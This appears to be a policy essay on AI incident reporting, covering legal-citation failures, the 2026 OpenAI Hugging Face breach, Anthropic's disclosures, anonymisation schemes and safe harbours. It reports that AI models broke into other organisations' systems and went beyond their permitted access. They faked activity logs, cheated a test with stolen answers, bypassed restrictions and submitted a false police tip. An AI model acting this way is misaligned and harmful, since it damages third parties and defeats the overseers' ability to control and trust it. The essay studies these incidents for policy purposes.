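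The number of new cases grew very quickly and now seems to be falling. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. According to Robert, Charlotin then recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter. At that pace the full quarter would reach about 200, although he may well find more cases later.

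Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. Lawyers may also have started checking their citations, or judges may have tired of writing about the problem. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so we can't tell from the counts how often the tools fail. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

The database also has more cases from places where court records are easy to search, so its coverage is strongest in the US. A separate tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, working only from published judgments, found at least 25 cases from 2026 in England and Wales with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Even in court, a failure that a judge deals with orally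 may never enter such a count.

### How many failures are missing?

Surveys suggest that failures are far more common than public records of them. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 51% of respondents whose organisations used AI said AI had caused at least one negative consequence, most often through inaccuracy. About 1,750 of the 1,993 respondents worked for organisations using AI, so roughly 890 reported a problem. The AI Incident Database, which covers the whole world and many years, had reached only incident number 1828 by November 2026.

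We can't infer from this what share of serious failures goes unrecorded. A "negative consequence" could be a bad summary that someone corrected in a minute, and two respondents could work for the same organisation. Managers may also forget failures or never hear of them, which would make the survey figure too low. But a single sample of fewer than 2,000 people yielded about half as many reports of trouble as the best-known database has incidents, so the database can't be capturing much of what happens inside companies.

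Charlotin's collection supports the same conclusion without relying on anyone's memory. It contains more cases than the AI Incident Database has incidents, although it covers only one type of failure in one setting. It is larger because lawyers, unlike other professionals, have opponents who check their work and judges who publish the result. There is no reason to think that AI is unusually bad at law.

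### The case against a wider duty

One remedy would be to make companies report failures of all their AI tools, but critics think the existing rules are already too heavy. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July amendments did little except allow more time. The technical standards that should make compliance easier are still mostly missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

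Cost is a stronger argument against treating every office tool as high-risk than against reporting its failures. Certifying a summariser could cost more than the summariser itself, while passing on a post-mortem that the engineers have already written is cheap apart from legal review. That review might well be the largest expense, and its cost would depend mainly on whether a court could use the report against the company. Small companies would feel the burden most. Orrick notes that the July amendments already let companies with fewer than 750 staff use simpler technical documents if they are also below certain financial limits, and a reporting duty could make similar allowances.

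The second worry is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. If 100,000 companies each had one AI failure a month, a duty to report all of them would produce 1.2 million reports a year. At 20 minutes each, reading them would take 400,000 hours, or about 250 full-time staff each working 1,600 hours a year.

A reporting threshold would reduce the regulator's workload. If only one failure in 500 was serious enough to report, the regulator would receive 2,400 reports and could spend ten hours on each with only 15 staff. These figures are invented, but they show that the objection applies mainly to a duty with no threshold. Choosing a threshold is difficult, though. If the same faulty update led twelve employers to reject a handful of people each, none of them might reach the threshold, and the regulator would miss the update.

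The critics' strongest argument is that most of these failures matter little to anyone outside the company. Ashdene loses €2 million because of a bad summary, and it will read the next lease more carefully whether or not a regulator asks. Other companies would benefit from hearing about the failure, but that seems a better reason for a voluntary scheme than for a legal duty to report.

The same argument doesn't work for the hiring filter or for claims triage, because the people harmed by the mistake are outside the company and usually can't see it, and the company may save money by rejecting them. A duty to report only failures that affect outsiders would leave out most coding agents and summarisers but would include the insurer whose program sends urgent claims to the back of the queue, a case the AI Act currently doesn't cover.

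## What did the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures of 2026 show?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of their AI systems breaking into or misusing other organisations' computers and websites during internal work. US law probably didn't require any of these accounts when the companies wrote them. Because both companies named themselves, outside researchers could question them, a victim could learn who had attacked it, and a state attorney general could sue one of them. But the companies decided when many of the facts came out and how closely anyone else could examine them.

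### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability internally. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) didn't identify the attacker because the company didn't yet know whose models were responsible.

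The notice was useful even without a name. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens. It also warned other companies that commercial AI models had refused to help analyse the attack, so defenders should have a model ready that they can run themselves. But Hugging Face assumed somebody had either got round a commercial model's safeguards or downloaded a model without any, so a reader would have prepared for criminals and had no reason to ask how AI companies contain their own tests.

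OpenAI gave the missing name five days later. The dates below for OpenAI's own actions come from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices some of the forbidden behaviour |
| 11 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
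| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | Hugging Face publishes a full report, and OpenAI adds a short update |
| 10 August | A California official says the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold |
| August | California's attorney general announces a formal investigation |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish their reports |
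| End of September | The attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| Mid-November | The attorney general sues OpenAI |

### What followed once OpenAI gave its name

Once OpenAI came forward, the two companies could combine Hugging Face's records of what the models did on its servers with OpenAI's records of what they did before they got there. Hugging Face's report, to which OpenAI contributed, ran to 23 pages, while OpenAI's own update that day consisted of seven bullet points (Fortune, 2026). But the update disclosed that the models had also used accounts on four other services, which Hugging Face might never have discovered. OpenAI (2026) said it would notify the owners of such services directly.

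Outside experts could now also direct questions to a named company. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) list a dozen questions that OpenAI's first statement left unanswered, such as how long the company took to notice the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings. They credit much of the early analysis to people posting in public, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

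By 26 August OpenAI had answered several of these questions. Its alert had come eight days after the models broke into Hugging Face. A team had seen warning signs in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July hadn't understood how much those signs mattered. Companies that never train a model can learn from this too, because knowledge inside OpenAI didn't reach the people who needed it.

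The name also gave public authorities someone to investigate. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records "to little avail", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could legally demand information, and at the end of September his office announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The lawsuit followed about six weeks later. It alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of deceptive safety claims.

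A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded more openness. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes an experimental model that OpenAI "released". OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype that it never meant to release. The difference matters because many AI laws apply only once a company offers a model to others.

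### What OpenAI still controlled

OpenAI's first statement said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but didn't say when. Readers learned only in August that the alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. The statement was less misleading than Cruise's crash report, since it also acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself. But it left out the warning signs from May, which OpenAI described publicly five weeks after the statement.

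OpenAI also set limits on the outside investigation. It gave METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, access to material covering the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded May and ended six days before OpenAI's own alert. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them.

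Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, thought the resulting report was good but said it hardly discussed OpenAI's failures as an organisation. Organisational failures are often what other companies most need to hear about. But without OpenAI's permission, METR and Redwood Research would have had no records, and what they published about the models' behaviour was unflattering.

A company can disclose one incident and not another. OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki in May, but the public didn't learn of it until Reuters reported it in September.

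### Was it a critical safety incident?

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena tested the breach against it. Three of the four kinds of incident it covers require injury, death or enormous damage, so they don't apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and applies only if several conditions all hold.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating, but it is hard to say what counts as deception by software. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The models might just have used every available means to finish the task. The case for deception became stronger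 in August, when METR reported that the models had faked parts of their activity logs.

The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this condition excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the condition is arguably met, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether its models would deceive it or attack a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, because the law excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior".

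Finally, the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to satisfy. The breach injured nobody and cost little, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities arguably raises the risk a bit. But OpenAI publicly called the breach a "warning shot" for the world, so it would find it awkward to argue that the breach revealed no serious new danger.

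Requiring all three conditions together makes the threshold higher than it looks. If each had a hypothetical 70% chance of applying, and they were independent, the chance that all three applied would be only 34%. The definition is also circular, because a developer often can't tell whether its model deceived it until someone has investigated, and a reporting law is meant to bring out the facts that an investigation needs.

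Jonathan Snow, of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR's evidence about the faked logs came out 16 days later, so Snow couldn't have taken it into account unless his office had seen it privately. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Outsiders can't check because the state keeps these reports confidential.

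A different answer would probably have changed little. OpenAI would have owed the state only a brief confidential report. It published its first account the day after it connected its models to the breach, and by late August it had voluntarily disclosed far more than the law could have required.

### What the EU heard

OpenAI also reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch suggest that this report was perhaps more important than telling the public, and they warn that similar events in future may not be reportable.

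Two features of the Act could let such an event go unreported. A serious incident has to cause grave harm, so a company might not have to report a model that broke out of a test if it caught the model before it reached anyone else. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI says an internal research prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't a prototype, also took part. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the reporting duty didn't apply, even though Hugging Face would have suffered much the same breach.

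### Anthropic's search of its own records

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did and wrote. In September, Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the search had missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the missing transcripts while collecting material to share with METR.

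Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many, and found no other cases as severe. While preparing records for an outsider, the company had found a gap that its own search had missed. Anthropic also described the four incidents together. The same partner had built all four tests, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet while Claude was told that it had no internet access. Readers can see this common source without knowing the partner's name, but they would have struggled to see it in four separate anonymous reports.

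In another case the deployer published first. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond what its testers allowed and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared 80 days later, alongside an independent report. The institute had a failure while using somebody else's model and published it under its own name, which is what critics want from deployers. But Ashdene would have gained much less from doing the same, because the institute's job is to find out how models misbehave and it has no customers to lose.

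### A false tip and twenty visa applications

On 9 October Anthropic published a further report about less severe behaviour on real websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and worked around restrictions on data that required payment or a token. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) named the company and its models but not the organisations affected. Anthropic said that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked it not to. It said this was also why it described each case in less detail than it otherwise would have.

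Withholding names made these reports less detailed, because the details would have identified the organisations. This is the opposite of the usual argument for anonymity, which is that it makes reports franker. The names soon came out anyway. A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), for *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department hadn't processed any of them.

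The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the recipients of another form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out sending forms. The model found a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators.

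The tip was dated 18 July, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the problem. The government says Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September, and the company published its report about two weeks later. A legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, as most do, would have shortened the wait only slightly, and better monitoring would have helped much more.

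The White House reacted the same day. Its new task force on superintelligence said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes this as the task force's first action. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement specified no penalties. The task force also demanded full transparency to the public and to the affected organisations, some of which had asked Anthropic not to name them. It didn't explain what a company should do when such a request conflicts with public transparency.

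### Will the next company disclose?

A cautious lawyer at another AI company could easily conclude that silence is safer. OpenAI volunteered an account that state officials said the reporting law didn't require, and less than four months later the same state sued it. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. As of July, according to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed such failures. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others had reported none, though they may have had some.

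So far, though, disclosures have become more common. Meta has since published an incident, and Anthropic kept publishing after California began investigating OpenAI. Bonta said at the end of September that his office was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*), and Anthropic published its account of the false tip nine days later. But all of these came before the lawsuit in November. An investigation is much less frightening to a company than a claim for damages or a court order, and it is too early to know how companies will respond to the suit.

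The suit also concerns how OpenAI tested its models and what it said about their safety, not its disclosure. In principle, a company that hid the same conduct would face the same claims, and perhaps another for the concealment. How much that risk matters to a company depends on how likely it is to be found out. Discovery was likely in this case because Hugging Face, the victim, had its own security team and more than 17,000 logged actions, and had already gone to the police. The case therefore can't show whether OpenAI would have come forward without that pressure.

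The false tip is better evidence of voluntary disclosure. The police had filed it as spam and would probably never have connected it with Anthropic. But Anthropic was still under some pressure, because it had already published several similar incidents, the government was watching it closely, and some of the websites belonged to federal agencies. An ordinary employer whose software rejects the wrong applicants has none of these reasons to disclose the failure.

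Since the breach, OpenAI's leaders have called for California to strengthen its reporting law, according to Mission Local. They may be sincere, but a stronger law would also serve OpenAI's interests, because a company that already discloses is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to disclose too.

The larger danger may be that companies search less. Anthropic could report the fourth incident and the false tip only because it searched its records, and a company that never looks finds nothing to disclose or conceal. Arnold and Llerena see the same problem in laws that require a report only when a company's own risk assessment finds something, because a careless assessment leads to fewer reports. They would set minimum standards for the assessments.

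## Can a deployer be hidden from the public but known to investigators?

A scheme can hide Ashdene's name from the public and still let investigators use it, as long as someone trustworthy holds the name and the published record doesn't reveal it. This is feasible for an ordinary employer if many other companies use similar software, but much harder for the few companies that train frontier models.

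### Who keeps the name?

The usual proposal is to give the deployer's name to an intermediary that can't punish anyone. Ashdene would report to this body, which would keep the name on file, ask follow-up questions and publish the report without the name. Wei and Heim think reporters may trust such a body more than a regulator. The intermediary also has less reason to discourage reports than a regulator, which may worry that they will reflect badly on its own work.

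An intermediary that can't regulate companies can still name them publicly. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which has no regulatory power, investigates accidents and publishes its findings with the airline's name. According to Wei and Heim, companies are more willing to join its investigations because they get access to information about the accident.

The intermediary still has to decide when to involve a regulator. If Ashdene fixed the fault and wrote to the 410 applicants, the intermediary could keep the company's name confidential. If Ashdene knew about the fault and went on using version 4.2, the intermediary should be able to tell someone who can stop it. Companies need to know this rule before they report, because Ashdene's lawyers won't rely on a promise of confidentiality with unwritten exceptions.

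### Codes, tiers and delays

A stable pseudonym lets outsiders see repeated failures without learning who is responsible. The intermediary gives Ashdene a code, such as D-0417, and prints it on every record about the company. If D-0417 appeared on six reports in a year, a researcher could ask the intermediary to investigate, even if the intermediary's staff had missed the pattern. The code should be a random number, because if the intermediary computed it from the company's name with a published formula, anyone could run a list of company names through the formula and look for a match.

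A stable code makes a company easier to identify because readers can combine clues from different reports. One report may reveal D-0417's industry, another its region, and a third a failure that a local newspaper covered. Anyone who recognises the company in the third report can then identify it in the others. The intermediary could reduce this risk by showing the codes only to researchers who agree not to identify companies, or by changing the codes every few years, though this would hide any pattern that continued after a change.

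With tiered access, different readers get different versions of the same report. For Ashdene's failure, the tiers might be:

- the intermediary keeps the full file, including the recruiter's phone number;
- a regulator gets the full file if the harm was grave or is continuing;
- approved researchers get Ashdene's code, the dates and the industry;
- Quillmere's other customers immediately get the version number and a description of the fault;
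- the public gets the description and the lesson.

This arrangement serves nearly everyone except the 410 applicants, who are in the lowest tier although they have the strongest claim to know. The intermediary could fix that by agreeing to confidentiality only if Ashdene writes to them.

A scheme could also publish the name later. A short delay gives Ashdene time to repair the fault and explain it, and weakens the deterrent only a little, but a long delay can defeat the purpose of publishing the name. In the US, people usually have 180 or 300 days to file a federal age-discrimination charge, depending on the state, so applicants who learned Ashdene's name after a year would often be too late to file.

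Naming companies only after repeated failures discourages them from filing the reports that the rule depends on. If the intermediary named a company at its third report in two years, a company that had filed two would have a strong reason to hide the next failure. A better rule would be to count only failures that somebody else discovered, or to name companies that didn't make the repairs they promised.

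### Grave harm and near misses

Confidentiality is easier to justify for near misses than for grave harm, so a scheme can require reports of grave harm and make reports of near misses voluntary, as many industries do. Wei and Heim found agreement in the research they reviewed that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. Under such a scheme, Ashdene would have to report the 410 rejections to a regulator under its own name. If the recruiter had caught the faulty update in testing, she could have reported it voluntarily and in confidence.

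The voluntary channel could easily be the more informative. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from medicine that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm. At 300 to 1, a scheme that accepted only reports of harm would exclude more than 99% of the events people could learn from.

The people harmed need their own way to report it. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. A rejected driver would probably complain to Ashdene, if to anyone. A single, well-known contact point would help. The US Coast Guard runs one that accepts reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each report to the right agency.

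### How a vague description becomes a name

Removing Ashdene's name isn't enough to hide it. Even if 2,000 companies use CV-screening software, readers may be able to identify Ashdene if the intermediary publishes a report about "a large transport employer in the north-west".

1. One company in 20 is in transport, which leaves 100.
2. One in 25 of those is in the north-west, which leaves four.
3. One in four of those is large, which leaves one.

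Each detail seems harmless, but together they identify Ashdene if companies are spread evenly across these groups. If companies fall into the groups at random, one other company on average will share Ashdene's description, and the chance that none will is about 37% (0.9995 to the power of 1,999). Real companies cluster, so the same description could fit a dozen employers near a big port and only one in a rural area.

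Naming the product makes Ashdene even easier to identify. If 600 of the 2,000 companies use Quillmere Screen, the average number of other companies that fit the description falls from 1 to 0.3, and the chance that Ashdene is the only one that fits rises to about 74%. But Quillmere's other customers need the product's name more than any other detail. The intermediary should therefore publish the name and leave out the region and size. About 30 transport companies that use Quillmere Screen would then fit the description.

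One safeguard is to publish a description only if it fits at least, for example, ten companies. Privacy researchers call this kind of rule k-anonymity. To apply it, the intermediary has to know roughly how many companies use the software, but private employers like Ashdene don't have to register their use. Some readers may also know enough to identify the company even when the description fits ten. A former Ashdene recruiter could recognise the failure from the date of the update alone.

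### What the missing detail costs

Ashdene's failure is fairly easy to disguise without losing the lesson. Other employers need to know that the program marked down anyone whose first job began before 1995, and that nobody tested the update on old applications. Neither fact points to Ashdene. A report about a coding agent that deleted a database could explain that the agent's account also had permission to delete the backups, without naming the company's industry.

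Sometimes a report can't explain a failure without details that may identify the deployer. If a diagnostic program misreads the scans of former miners because it learned from patients in cities, the report has to mention the miners, and there may be only one hospital near them. Other hospitals would learn nothing from a report that said only "a diagnostic program misread some scans". Someone who understands the failure therefore has to choose what to remove. Software that deletes every place name would remove the cause from the hospital's report and might still leave Ashdene identifiable.

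Anonymity hardly works for frontier developers. If only six companies train models on the necessary scale, readers start with six candidates, and one fact about the model or the test may leave only one. Other developers start with fewer candidates because each knows the report isn't its own. California's anonymised annual summaries will have this problem.

Removing more detail also does more harm with these incidents, because many of them are new kinds of failure and other developers need to know exactly how a model got out of a test. It may not hide the company, since newspapers may already have published some of the same facts. It would be more realistic to assume that readers will work out the company's name, and to protect candour by limiting how others can use the report.

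### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed industry proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance published as a draft on 4 August 2026. The alliance had more than 120 members by then, including large potential deployers such as Visa and Capital One, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hadn't joined. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat as SAFE's lead drafters.

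Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes incidents that members would have to report. These include an AI system getting into somebody else's computers without authorisation, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects it isn't allowed to. Members would also report certain near misses. A company would have to report even if it believed its agent was in a simulation, so the draft would cover incidents like the ones Anthropic found in its misconfigured tests.

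The draft gives members these deadlines:

- They notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate.
- They provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

The 30-day deadline makes SAFE less confidential than it sounds. If members publish these reports themselves, as the account in Cybersecurity Dive implies, readers will know whose agent was involved. But the deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a lawyer worried about a claim could probably use the legal constraints to delay a report for a long time.

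SAFE would preserve details such as the agent's instructions, the tools it used and its permissions, which are much better evidence than press reports contain. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder, because it can log everything the agent does. Those logs could also help a plaintiff. Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, and TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* notes that the draft leaves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties in place.

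Ashdene would have nothing to report to SAFE, because a program that marks down older applicants hasn't broken into anything or leaked any data. SAFE may also change, because the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists it as a request for comments.

### Proposals with a wider scope

A proposed US federal hub would accept reports of failures like Ashdene's. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan, which was written for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. Companies, researchers, whistleblowers and members of the public could report voluntarily. The plan uses the OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards, so it covers discrimination as well as security breaches. Robusto makes a similar case in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible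 Innovation.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and doesn't regulate companies, would probably host the hub. Reporters could reveal their identity to the hub's staff and nobody else. They might also get earlier or fuller access to the data if they let the hub share a redacted version of their own report. Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year.

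Croxton and colleagues are less careful about what happens next. They suggest that staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court, while taking steps to minimise retribution. Ashdene's lawyers would want to know what those steps were. NASA's promise to pilots, by contrast, is credible because NASA keeps ordinary reports from the aviation regulator altogether.

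*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining three kinds of reporting. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, other people could report voluntarily, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have a separate, accessible channel. A central authority would set minimum requirements for agencies to adapt to their own sectors, and an independent agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents. CSET rejects relying on voluntary reports alone because voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare.

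MITRE, a non-profit that maintains the main US list of software vulnerabilities, already runs a smaller scheme called AI Incident Sharing, which it launched in 2024. Anyone can submit an incident, and contributing organisations receive anonymised data.

| Scheme | Who runs it | Who reports | Who learns the name | Does Ashdene's failure fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (draft) | An industry body | Its members | SAFE and affected organisations, then perhaps the public | No |
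| AI Incident Sharing | MITRE | Anyone | MITRE | Perhaps |
| CSET's hybrid | Government agencies, with a separate investigator | Some organisations by law, anyone else by choice | The agency that receives the report | Yes, at least through the voluntary and public channels |
| Federal hub | Probably NIST | Anyone, by choice | The hub's staff, and possibly other agencies | Yes |

None of these proposals emphasizes giving each deployer a stable code, although this is an easy way to let outside researchers spot repeated failures at the same deployer.

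### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, concentrates on fixing existing laws. It recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents that their models cause during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules about which data developers must keep. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made them.

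OpenAI had control over the investigation of the Hugging Face breach and chose the period that outsiders could examine. An independent investigator would remove much of that control, but EU law doesn't require an independent investigation. It also doesn't require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry, as GovAI points out.

The recommendations concern frontier developers, so most deployers would still have no duty to report. Matias and Zhang argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that this scope is too narrow. By early 2026, people had downloaded or deployed hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many of them for finance and business operations. Researchers at the University of Toronto also showed that a freely available model could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

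### What would a safe harbour protect?

GovAI also recommends trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. The term covers several protections. A regulator can promise not to fine a company for a failure it reports. A law can forbid anyone to use the report as evidence, while leaving plaintiffs free to prove the failure from logs and witnesses. A law could also remove the company's liability for the harm itself.

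Ashdene mainly fears claims from the applicants, so a regulator's promise wouldn't reassure it much. Cancelling its liability would reassure it, but the applicants would lose their claims. Protecting only the report is a better compromise, because the applicants would be no worse off than if Ashdene had never written it, and other employers could learn why the program failed.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours for a scheme set up by regulation and a deposit for a voluntary one. Developers would pay the deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Unlike a safe harbour alone, this gives them something to lose by staying silent. For example, if a developer paid $5 million and got $1 million back each year, it could lose the remaining $4 million if it concealed an incident in its second year and somebody found out.

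The US government has begun to move in this direction. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that NIST and two security agencies issued in October 2026. The guidance creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses in which an AI agent, without being told to, compromises the controls its operator has set. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Hoefer notes that candid reports could also help plaintiffs and prosecutors.

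In November, the White House's AI task force encouraged regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks, according to *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (Marchive, 2026). A presidential memo in December gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats by easing companies' liability, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026).

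The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, but leaves them responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat. These details come from 정 (2026), *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, a Korean account of a Bloomberg story. The memo is meant to extend the protections of a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, which was due to expire on 11 December. An unfair hiring program isn't a cyber threat, so neither the memo nor the law would probably protect Ashdene.

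### Can an industry scheme be independent?

Critics of SAFE worry that the industry would control it. Gabriel Accascina, the pilot and former UN official who wrote the CircleID article, points out that NASA is a public body with no commercial interest in aviation, and that SAFE has no comparable body. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Whoever runs the scheme will decide what counts as an incident, and companies close to the leading AI markets will tend to define incidents around their own concerns.

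The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) replies that no single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings. That would protect one member from another, such as Cisco from Nvidia, but it wouldn't stop the members from agreeing on a threshold that suits them all. Accascina's more practical answer is that public bodies such as the OECD could help design the categories and distribute the lessons without seeing confidential reports or having a veto.

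If a government agency hosts the hub, a company might reasonably wonder whether officials outside the hub could get its name. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that staff at a supposedly independent AI centre in the US Commerce Department, which also includes NIST, were reporting informally to the White House. Robusto proposes putting the confidentiality guarantee in legislation, which is much harder to change than an agency's policy.

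### Who gets the lessons?

Only the members of a confidential scheme may learn from it. Frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how they use this agreement unclear. Ashdene and Quillmere would learn nothing from such an agreement, even if both relied on a signatory's model.

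SAFE's draft envisages publishing tests, detection rules and guidance where appropriate. Accascina would go further and make publication the default, with narrow, reviewable exceptions that expire. A company could correct errors in a report about its failure and point out real dangers, but it wouldn't be the only judge of whether publication was safe. Publishing by default would end the exclusive access that gives companies a reason to join. Members could get the lessons a few weeks early, which would preserve some of that advantage and give them time to fix dangerous flaws.

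### Immunity for powerful companies

Safe harbours could also let rich companies escape the consequences of carelessness. A commenter on the CircleID article thought it would be hard to persuade lawmakers to give AI companies the immunity that pilots get, especially after the breaches of 2026. A pilot who reports a mistake risks losing a licence and a livelihood, whereas an AI company can afford lawyers and may have endangered other people to save money. The November advice to regulators strengthens this worry.

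The best reply is to keep the protection narrow. It could cover only the report, require the company to file promptly and repair the fault, and exclude deliberate or reckless conduct. It could also expire unless lawmakers renew it. This trial period would show whether companies report more when protected, although more reports might just reflect more incidents. Lawmakers could make the test more convincing by offering the protection in some industries first and comparing them with the rest.

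### How would anyone detect silence?

The most difficult objection is that a company can choose not to report. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits. The CircleID commenter asked what SAFE could offer when nobody can watch AI systems the way air traffic controllers watch aircraft. Accascina answered, correctly, that a common system of record would be better than none, but it wouldn't help anyone find the missing reports.

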